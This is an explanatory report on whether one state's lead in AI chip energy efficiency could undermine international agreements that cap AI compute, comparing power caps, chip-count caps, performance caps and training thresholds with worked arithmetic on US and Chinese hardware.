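# Can a hardware efficiency lead by one state undermine agreements that restrict AI compute?

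## What compute limits restrict and what a hardware efficiency lead is

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several international agreements to limit it, mostly because they fear that unchecked AI development could end in catastrophe. An equal limit may not give states equal compute, because chips don't improve at the same speed everywhere. If an agreement allows two states the same amount of electricity for AI, but one state's chips do three times as much work per unit of electricity, that state has three times the compute without breaking any rule. The question is whether such a hardware efficiency lead can undermine the agreement.

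At the end of November 2026, no agreement between states to limit compute was in force. The United States and China had agreed in September to open a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Proposals multiplied during 2026, including AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which lays out a US–Chinese deal to delay superintelligence, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. More than a thousand employees of AI companies also called for an international effort to pace development.

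### Why the proposals target chips

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and AI chips are hard to make. An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $34,000 at launch, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory they use, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the finest circuits.

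This concentration makes a limit look enforceable. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, in the worst case, halt production, because so few plants exist. The Chinese company Huawei is one notable exception to the shared supply chain. After US export controls cut off its access to TSMC, Huawei built its Ascend chips through a separate chain, and these made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. This exception matters here because the two supply chains can improve at different speeds.

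People with opposite aims agree that chips are important to AI development. *2028* (2026), a paper by the AI company Anthropic on how the United States can stay ahead of China, names access to chips as the most important ingredient for developing AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both countries stop. Its draft agreement also centres on chips, because they are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them.

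### Units of compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. An agreement can limit either the size of a computation, measured in FLOP, or the speed of hardware, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Since FLOP/s figures run to twenty digits, analysts often express a stock of chips as a number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this number by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's (about 2 × 10¹⁵), then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

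Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need roughly a week for a computation of 10²² FLOP and two years for one of 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run with a public estimate in mid-2026. That run would take the same sixteen chips about a thousand years, and it would take 100,000 H100s about two months.

### Hardware efficiency and where it comes from

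Hardware efficiency is the amount of computation a chip performs per unit of electricity. The usual measure is FLOP/s per watt, which equals FLOP per joule. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), an H100 reaches up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic.

One can also measure efficiency as computation per dollar or per chip, and the results differ widely. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so the gain per dollar is about 37-fold. Performance per dollar also changes with market prices. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so the chip became more cost-effective without any change to its design. Efficiency per watt depends much more on engineering than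 on pricing, and it determines how much computation a state can get from a fixed supply of power. For these reasons, "hardware efficiency" below means computation per unit of electricity, except where the text specifies dollars or chips.

Hardware can become more efficient in several ways. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* notes that smaller transistors do the same work with less power. Faster memory reduces the time a processor spends waiting for data. Better packaging, the way manufacturers join the parts of a chip, puts more memory close to the processor and widens the connections between them.

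Lower numerical precision has been another large source of efficiency gains. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 makes them less exact, but AI models tolerate the loss, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. A state that is behind on precision can therefore catch up, because the leader has little or no room left to improve. The same may not be true of transistors.

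Networking and system design also affect efficiency. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia system in which one group of chips handles the memory-heavy part of the work and another handles the calculation-heavy part. Both groups spend less time idle, although their peak FLOP/s stays the same.

This last point makes limits harder to draft, because a count of operations does not capture some improvements. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. The Epoch AI index behind the first figure includes memory and communication between chips. A limit in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents would not have captured the difference, a factor of nearly 1.8.

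A hardware efficiency lead is the ratio of one state's hardware efficiency to that of a less efficient rival. The first state is the leader and the second is the laggard. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, so a state that ran only B200s would have a lead of about three over a state that ran only A100s. Real states run a mixture of old and new chips, so the relevant ratio compares all the chips each has in use. This ratio is usually smaller than the one between their best chips.

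### What an agreement can limit

An agreement can apply its limit at several points between the chip factory and the finished model, and nothing stops negotiators from combining them.

Parties could agree to cap the number of chips their factories make each year. Plan A, the deal that *AI 2040* recommends, holds such a cap in reserve for consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments might cap production of these chips and let manufacturers trade permits if production were on course to roughly double.

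A limit can also apply to the number of chips that a party buys or holds. The closest real example comes from US export policy, not from an agreement. The US Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fudan University. That limit covers only one chip model. If a treaty limited the number of chips without specifying the model, each party would have good reason to make every chip as powerful as possible.

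A performance cap avoids this problem because it limits the total computing speed of a state's AI chips, measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents. Existing drafts apply the idea on a smaller scale. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A cap on a whole state could use the same unit, with a limit of, say, five million H100-equivalents per state. A cap in FLOP/s would also have to specify the number format, because 10²⁰ FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 50,000 in 8-bit.

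A power cap limits the electricity that a state's AI data centres may draw. None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare includes one, although five would monitor electricity use to find hidden sites. A hypothetical cap of ten gigawatts per state would allow about ten million H100s to run, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts. Sites with large power loads are hard to hide because satellites can pick out the cooling equipment they need. The weakness of a power cap is that better chips do more computation with the same amount of power.

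Most draft agreements that set numerical limits use a training threshold, which caps the FLOP anyone may use to train one model. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upward. The other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison put the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. This thousandfold spread reflects the fact that, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would violate the strictest of these bans but not the others.

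The remaining option restricts how companies use compute, not how much they have. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The proposal is for American companies, though the group thinks an international version would be broadly similar. A company that doubled its total compute, whether with more chips or better ones, could also double the amount it used to make models more capable.

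### Hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises as training methods and data improve, and it needs no new chips. A simple product separates it from hardware efficiency:

effective compute = power × time × hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying power in watts by time in seconds and hardware efficiency in FLOP per joule gives a number of FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much each FLOP is worth compared with a FLOP used by an older method.

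Algorithmic efficiency has grown faster than the energy efficiency of leading chips, which has risen by about 40% a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic efficiency grows about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year after adjusting for the fall in hardware prices. This adjustment is necessary because better chips also make a given capability cheaper, so price data alone would overstate algorithmic progress.

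One reason to worry about a hardware lead is that it may be harder for the lagging state to close than an algorithmic lead, even if it grows more slowly. Algorithms spread between states. The AI Futures Project judges that much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in the US and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Nobody can copy a chip factory in this way.

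Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms lower the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model, so a training threshold has to come down over time. Better hardware doesn't change that amount, but lets a developer fit it into a smaller building, which is harder to find.

### The question in two parts

The first part is the technical question of whether a hardware efficiency lead gives the leader more capable AI while both states keep to the limits. The answer depends on which quantity the agreement limits, how large the lead is, and how much capability improves with extra compute.

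The second part is the political question of whether the prospect of such an edge would keep states from signing an agreement or make them leave it later. A state might leave through breakout, which means quitting or openly violating the agreement and building up as fast as possible, and the leader would have better chips to build with. States might also fail to reach an agreement at all because of what bargaining theorists call a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from an agreement, but one expects to be strong enough later to demand better terms and cannot credibly promise not to do so.

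The size of the advantage that an efficiency lead gives does not settle whether the lagging state would sign an agreement. That state might refuse because of a small advantage if it could not measure it in advance, and it might accept a large one if the alternative were worse. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An equal limit low enough to constrain both countries could remove most of the American advantage in quantity. China would then have to weigh its remaining disadvantage in efficiency against the gap it faces without an agreement.

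## The arithmetic: what a lead does under each kind of limit

The computing speed of a state's data centres is the product of three quantities:

computing speed = power × hardware efficiency × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real workload achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40% is a reasonable figure for large training runs.

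If two states have the same power and the same utilisation, only hardware efficiency separates them. The ratio between their computing speeds then changes as follows:

ratio after t years = starting ratio × ((1 + gA) / (1 + gB))^t

Here gA and gB are the yearly rates at which states A and B improve their hardware efficiency, written as decimals (0.4 for 40%). Because the improvements compound, a modest difference in rates becomes a large difference in compute within a decade.

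### A power cap

Suppose that two states start with identical chips and agree that each may use 1 gigawatt for AI. A single large site can use about that much. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. An H100 uses roughly a kilowatt, including cooling and other equipment, so each state can run a million of them. Together, a million H100s are rated at about 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and deliver about 4 × 10²⁰ at 40% utilisation. At that speed, either state could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two weeks.

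Suppose the leader improves its chips by 40% a year, the trend in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while the laggard does not improve. After five years the leader has 5.4 (1.4⁵) times the laggard's compute, and after ten years it has 29 times. The leader could then repeat the Grok 4 run in half a day, while the laggard would still need two weeks.

If the laggard improves by 20% a year, the ratio is much smaller, at 2.2 after five years and 4.7 after ten. By the same formula, a state that started 5.4 times behind but improved by 40% a year against its rival's 20% would draw level in about 11 years.

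Small errors in the assumed rates of improvement compound over long periods. If the leader improved by 50% a year rather than 40%, its advantage over a stagnant laggard after ten years would be 58-fold rather than 29-fold. A state deciding whether to sign a ten-year power cap would need to forecast both the leader's rate and the laggard's.

These ratios assume that each state runs only its newest chips, but the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that older generations have stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. If the leader split its power evenly among chips from the latest four years, its stock would be about 65% as efficient as its newest chip. The five-year ratio would then be 3.5, and the ten-year ratio 19. Old chips delay the leader's advantage by a little over a year but do not slow its growth afterwards. A power cap also gives the leader a reason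 to retire old chips early, since the power they use could run more efficient ones.

If both states' hardware efficiency improved at the same rate, the ratio between their compute would stay the same, but the total would still grow. At 40% a year, each state would have 5.4 times its original compute after five years under an unchanged cap.

### Why more chips don't help under a power cap

A state with worse chips can normally compensate by building more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, links 384 Ascend 910C chips into one system. It outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but draws about four times the power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that this design is sensible for a country with plenty of electricity, and notes that China has added the equivalent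 of the entire US grid since 2011.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses the same approach at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies 170 megawatts to its computing equipment. Epoch AI expects this to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 megawatts by early 2028, which would increase compute by about three quarters while roughly doubling power.

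In the two-state example, a laggard whose hardware efficiency had not improved could match the leader after five years by running 5.4 gigawatts instead of one. At $56 per megawatt-hour, a price that Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025, electricity for the extra 4.4 gigawatts would cost about $2.1 billion a year. Building the data centres would cost around $165 billion at Horinger's cost per megawatt. Several large states could afford that if they thought the stakes were high enough.

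A power cap prevents a state from making up for less efficient chips by using more electricity, however much it is willing to pay. Under equal caps, China could run only one CloudMatrix system for every four Nvidia systems, although each CloudMatrix system would be somewhat faster. An equal cap therefore looks neutral but restricts electricity, which the laggard has in abundance, while leaving the leader's advantage in efficiency unrestricted. If a laggard with cheap electricity cared only about the ratio of its compute to the leader's, an equal power cap could be worse for it than no cap.

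### A cap on the number of chips

If each state could own a million AI chips of any kind, the ratio of their compute would depend on speed per chip. If power per chip stays constant, speed per chip rises as fast as hardware efficiency, and the ratios are again 5.4 and 29. But this limit doesn't cap power per chip, so a leader that also doubled the electricity each chip used would have 10.8 times the laggard's compute after five years.

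The laggard could also partly make up for poor efficiency by building larger chips that use more power, which a power cap would not allow. Cooling, manufacturing and the definition of a chip all limit this approach. The Ascend 910C, for instance, combines two pieces of silicon in one package. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count it as one chip or two, which would change Huawei's allowance by a factor of two.

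### A performance cap

A performance cap avoids these difficulties. In an example from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s would allow a developer five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s. The developer with older chips is allowed more of them, so the permitted speed is the same.

Suppose each state may have a million H100-equivalents. The ratio of their permitted compute stays at 1 however much the chips improve, and the laggard can reach the cap by adding more of its weaker chips. An adjustable power cap could also hold the ratio at 1 if the leader's allowance shrank by about 29% a year to cancel a 40% annual improvement in efficiency, but inspectors would then need to measure efficiency as well as power.

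The leader still pays less for electricity. After five years it could run its million H100-equivalents on 186 megawatts, while the laggard would need the full gigawatt. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the leader would pay $91 million a year and the laggard $490 million. That gap of about $400 million a year is small compared with the cost of the equipment. Epoch AI's estimates come to about $79,000 per H100-equivalent at Horinger and $50,000 at New Carlisle, or $79 billion and $50 billion for a million. A rich laggard can afford the extra electricity and would then have as much compute as the leader, which a power cap would not allow.

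### A training threshold

A training threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP allows both states the same amount of compute per training run, and better chips only let them finish sooner. With a gigawatt each, the laggard could complete a run at the threshold in about 42 minutes, and the leader, after five years, could complete it in about eight.

The weakness of a threshold is that it does not limit how many runs a state may do. In a year, the laggard could train about 13,000 models at the limit and the leader about 68,000. Most of these models would be pointless as products, but developers learn which methods work by running many experiments, and the leader could run about five times as many.

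Current thresholds also leave out inference, the compute spent running a model after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a model can become more capable, and riskier, without further training if it reasons for longer or if its operator samples many answers and picks the best. Two states with identical models could get different results, because the leader could run 5.4 times as many copies or let each copy work for longer.

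Negotiators could narrow the gap by combining a threshold with a limit on speed. Two of the proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and prohibit processing speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At full speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take both the leader and the laggard about three years under the lower speed limit and 116 days under the higher one.

The four limits compare as follows when the leader improves by 40% a year and both states start level.

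| Limit | Each state may have | Leader's compute relative to a stagnant laggard's, after 5 and 10 years | The same, if the laggard improves by 20% a year | Can the laggard compensate with more chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cap | 1 gigawatt | 5.4 and 29 | 2.2 and 4.7 | No |
| Chip-count cap | 1 million chips of equal power | 5.4 and 29 | 2.2 and 4.7 | No, though larger chips would help |
| Performance cap | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes, up to the cap |
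| Training threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP per model | 1 and 1 for the largest model; no limit on total compute | 1 and 1 for the largest model; no limit on total compute | Yes |

### Small clusters

Agreements that monitor large data centres usually exempt small groups of chips, and these exemptions show most clearly how counting chips differs from counting performance. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, exempts 16 H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them at 40% utilisation achieve 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years. Few people would wait that long to break a rule, especially while their chips aged. (The estimate of two years for the same chips assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and 50% utilisation.)

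If the exemption covered any sixteen chips, it would become unsafe as chips improved, because a prohibited training run would go from impractical to easy. Sixteen chips that were 5.4 times as fast could finish the run in about 11 months. After ten years of improvement at 40% a year, sixteen new chips could finish it in two months.

Scher and colleagues actually propose an exemption for 16 H100-equivalents, which does not weaken in this way. Once chips are 5.4 times as fast, the exemption covers only two, since three would slightly exceed the limit. The prohibited run still takes about five years. Better algorithms are a separate problem and weaken both kinds of rule.

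### Growth after breakout

A performance cap holds back the leader only for as long as the leader observes it. Suppose that after five years both states have exactly a million H100-equivalents, and both then leave the agreement. Each builds a gigawatt of new data centres a year and fills them with its best chips. The leader adds 5.4 million H100-equivalents a year and the laggard adds one million. If chips stop improving at that point, to keep the sum simple, the ratio between them is:

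ratio t years after breakout = (1 + 5.4t) / (1 + t)

It reaches 2.5 after six months, 3.2 after a year and 3.9 after two, and approaches 5.4 in the long run. The leader would have five million H100-equivalents in about nine months, while the laggard would need four years.

Under a power cap, the leader would have 5.4 times as much compute before breakout, and breakout would not change that ratio because both states' compute would grow in proportion. A performance cap therefore postpones the leader's advantage but cannot remove it.

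The leader might also start faster than the formula suggests. If it entered the agreement with a gigawatt of data centres and replaced its chips as they improved, by year five it would need only 186 megawatts to reach the cap. The other 814 megawatts of capacity could stand empty but connected to the grid. Filling it with new chips would take the leader from one million H100-equivalents to 5.4 million without new buildings.

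The same arithmetic should discourage the laggard from leaving the agreement first. Suppose it left and built for a full year before the leader responded. It would have two million H100-equivalents to the leader's one million. Once the leader began building at the same rate in gigawatts, it would catch up in less than three months because it gets more compute from each gigawatt. The laggard would therefore gain little from its head start, unless a few months of superiority were enough for its purposes.

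In practice, the supply of chips would probably matter more than the supply of power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that chip production in 2025 was limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, rather than by the processors themselves. The four largest chip designers used around 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory but only 12% of its advanced logic.

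Efficiency also matters when memory is scarce, because a better design gets more compute from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia's advantage in total compute, which would only halve, from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, enough to match Nvidia's, Epoch AI estimates that it would produce only about 11% as much compute, because it would get less from each gigabyte.

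The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping US export controls, reaches a similar conclusion about the near future. It says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that three million imported H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. So a laggard that imports chips can match the leader's compute during an agreement and still grow slowly after a breakout, because the leader would almost certainly stop selling to it.

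A limit on yearly chip production could slow both states, and Scher and colleagues would allow one for this purpose. If the limit were 100,000 chips a year for each state, the leader would add 540,000 H100-equivalents a year and the laggard 100,000. A limit set in H100-equivalents would equalise what they added during the agreement, but their factories would still differ in what they could make after the limit ended.

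### Rated speed and useful speed

These calculations use rated speeds and assume the same utilisation everywhere, though real utilisation varies a good deal. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked a standard training task on H100s through 2024. Better software alone raised utilisation from 34% to 54% in 16-bit arithmetic and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit. The 16-bit gain, nearly 1.6-fold, was worth more than a year of hardware improvement at 40% a year. Such gains cannot continue for long because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A state at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5, while hardware efficiency can keep compounding.

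Differences in utilisation can also widen a lead. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are catching up in their specifications but depend on unstable, poorly documented software. If the laggard in the example achieved 25% utilisation and the leader 40%, the five-year ratio under a power cap would be 8.6 instead of 5.4. Under a performance cap, which limits rated speed, it would be 1.6 instead of 1.

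Numerical precision causes a different kind of error. Scher and colleagues score a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 gets almost the same score in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, since it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This stops a state from shrinking its declared total by choosing a convenient format. But a chip that can also work in 4 bits does twice as many operations as it would in 8 bits, for the same score. If training worked equally well in 4 bits, a cluster at the 16-chip limit could finish 10²⁴ operations in one year, while 8-bit chips at the same utilisation would need two. Even a limit on performance can therefore allow a little more training than intended, though this can happen only once or twice, because formats have little room left to shrink.

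Memory can matter more than either. When a language model reads a prompt, it processes many words at once, and its speed is limited by how fast the chip can calculate. When it writes an answer, it produces one word at a time and must fetch much of the model from memory for each, so the chip often waits for data. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two generations of Nvidia systems running the same large model. The specifications implied that the newer system would do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar, but in tests it did up to 2.31 times as much. Much of the difference came from the newer system's larger memory, which let it divide the work in a way that the older one didn't have room for.

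The size of a lead can therefore depend on the workload. CloudMatrix 384 needs far more power than Nvidia's GB200 system, but it also contains far more memory. Tom's Hardware lists 11.4 kilowatts per terabyte of memory for Huawei and 10.5 for Nvidia, so Nvidia leads by a factor of only 1.1. For tasks limited by memory capacity, an equal power cap would hurt China much less than a comparison of FLOP/s suggests.

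A large task is split among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so slow links leave chips idle without changing their rated speed. Memory speed is also hard to compare across designs. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* explains that the usual measure covers memory outside the processor, but some chips have memory built into the processor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100-equivalents for lack of a better measure, while acknowledging that they miss these differences.

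A performance cap would need an agreed way to convert between types of chip. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) addresses the same problem on a smaller scale, within single AI companies that may own Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. It proposes that companies convert all their chips into one unit and publish the conversion ratios. States would bargain over those ratios. If the leader's chips did 1.85 times as much useful work as their rating implied, the discrepancy SemiAnalysis found, an equal cap would leave the leader with 1.85 times the useful compute.

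Negotiators could use measured performance instead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, has a benchmark that replays the work of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt of measured power. This captures both hardware efficiency and utilisation, but only for one kind of work. The states would have to agree on which tasks to test, and each would gain from choosing tasks its own chips did badly, because a lower-scoring chip would use up less of its owner's allowance.

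## How large hardware leads have been and how long they could last

The two-state example assumed that the leader's chips become 40% more efficient each year while the laggard's don't improve. Measurements support the first assumption fairly well. The second is harder to defend, even for China, whose chip industry the United States has tried to hold back for years.

### How fast AI chips improve

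The 40% figure comes from manufacturers' specifications, which supply most of the numbers in Epoch AI's database of more than 180 AI processors. In October 2024, Epoch AI found that computation per watt in 16-bit arithmetic had doubled about every two years among the leading processors. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older Epoch AI study, found that it doubled every three years among the graphics processors used for machine learning. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports that speed per chip grew 36% a year and attributes this to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI.

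| What improves | Gain per year | Doubling time | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per watt, leading chips | 40% | 2 years | 5.4-fold | 29-fold |
| Computation per watt, older estimate | 26% | 3 years | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 years | 4.7-fold | 22-fold |
| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years | 7.3-fold | 54-fold |

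If the older estimate of efficiency growth is more accurate, a lagging state whose hardware efficiency did not improve for a decade would fall behind by a factor of 10, not 29.

Epoch AI calculated performance per dollar by adding up the rated performance of the chips sold in each quarter, across 24 chip models, and dividing it by what buyers spent in constant dollars. The series covers only twelve quarters, and the 90% confidence interval for annual improvement runs from 36% to 66%. Over ten years, those rates would compound to gains of 22-fold and 159-fold. The prices are also not directly comparable, because Epoch AI counts Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit.

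Hardware progress comes in jumps. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If performance per watt improves in similar steps, a state that signed a power cap just before a new generation arrived could see the gap widen sharply in the cap's first year or two, regardless of the long-run trend.

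These rates describe only chips, which Epoch AI estimates use about 40% of a data centre's power. Networking, cooling and other equipment use the rest. Halving the chips' power use without changing their performance would therefore cut the site's consumption by only 20%. Doubling their performance at the same power would double the site's output, provided the other equipment could keep up. Nvidia has mostly used its gains to raise performance rather than cut power, so the 40% trend in chip efficiency remains a reasonable guide to what a power cap would allow.

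### How much room physics leaves

Chips cannot become more efficient forever. Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, which loses energy in three ways. Transistors use energy when they switch, charging the wires between them takes energy, and some current leaks even when nothing is switching. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the minimum energy lost in each way. They combined engineering estimates and data on real chips with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature).

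"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule for the best possible CMOS processor. That is about 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. If the leader's efficiency improved by 40% a year, it would reach the central limit around 2039, the low one around 2035 and the high one around 2044. A ten-year agreement signed in 2027 would probably expire before the leader reached the limit, though under the low estimate the leader would reach it about eight years in.

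The limit also caps any lead. A laggard whose chips stayed at 2023 efficiency levels could not fall much more than 200-fold behind, unless the leader found a replacement for CMOS. Once the leader reached the limit, every improvement by the laggard would narrow the gap.

Nvidia's plans show no slowdown yet. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia claims Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, Blackwell. Rubin is rated for only about 2.6 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the B300, the fastest Blackwell chip, so much of the claimed gain presumably comes from memory, networking and the choice of test. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, aims to bring two denser manufacturing processes into production by 2029.

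### Export controls as a test

US export controls on China are the closest thing to an experiment in which one side's chips improve while the other's are held back. Since 2019 the United States has worked with the Netherlands to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China. In October 2022 it banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. It tightened the rules a year later and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The experiment is imperfect because the United States changed the rules several times and Chinese companies found ways around them.

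The controls have clearly held back Chinese chip manufacturing. Chinese designers depend on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which has no EUV machines and has to print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030, with both manufacturers improving at about the same pace.

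The gap in speed per chip is much larger, because Nvidia also puts more silicon into each chip and designs it differently. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps and concluded that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, gives a gap of five to eight times that could widen to 17, but these numbers are not a separate estimate because Feith cites McGuire for them. Both men argue for keeping or strengthening the controls.

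Epoch AI's own comparison gives similar results. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second, 6.75 times as many as Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, which performs 2 × 10¹⁵. Epoch AI expected this ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. This analysis also relies on the companies' roadmaps, and either company could miss its targets.

By contrast, an earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the gap on paper had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold between Huawei's Ascend 910C and Nvidia's B200. But a teardown of the 910C found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so it was only partly a Chinese product. Huawei relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for the Ascend 950, and it shrank the two pieces of silicon in each chip from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain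 a defect. The 950 is weaker than the 910C by McGuire's measure, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. The earlier narrowing therefore reflects Huawei's access to foreign factories more than the capability of China's own.

Huawei trails by less on other measures. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and finds that the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar. The two chips are roughly tied in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more when a model is generating its answers.

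### The gap per watt

Few sources compare the performance per watt of American and Chinese chips, although the effect of a power cap depends on it. Data on whole sites allow a rough estimate. Huawei's Horinger data centre uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A second site with Huawei chips, which may serve ByteDance according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, has 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts each. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. If Colossus 2 draws a full gigawatt, it uses 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

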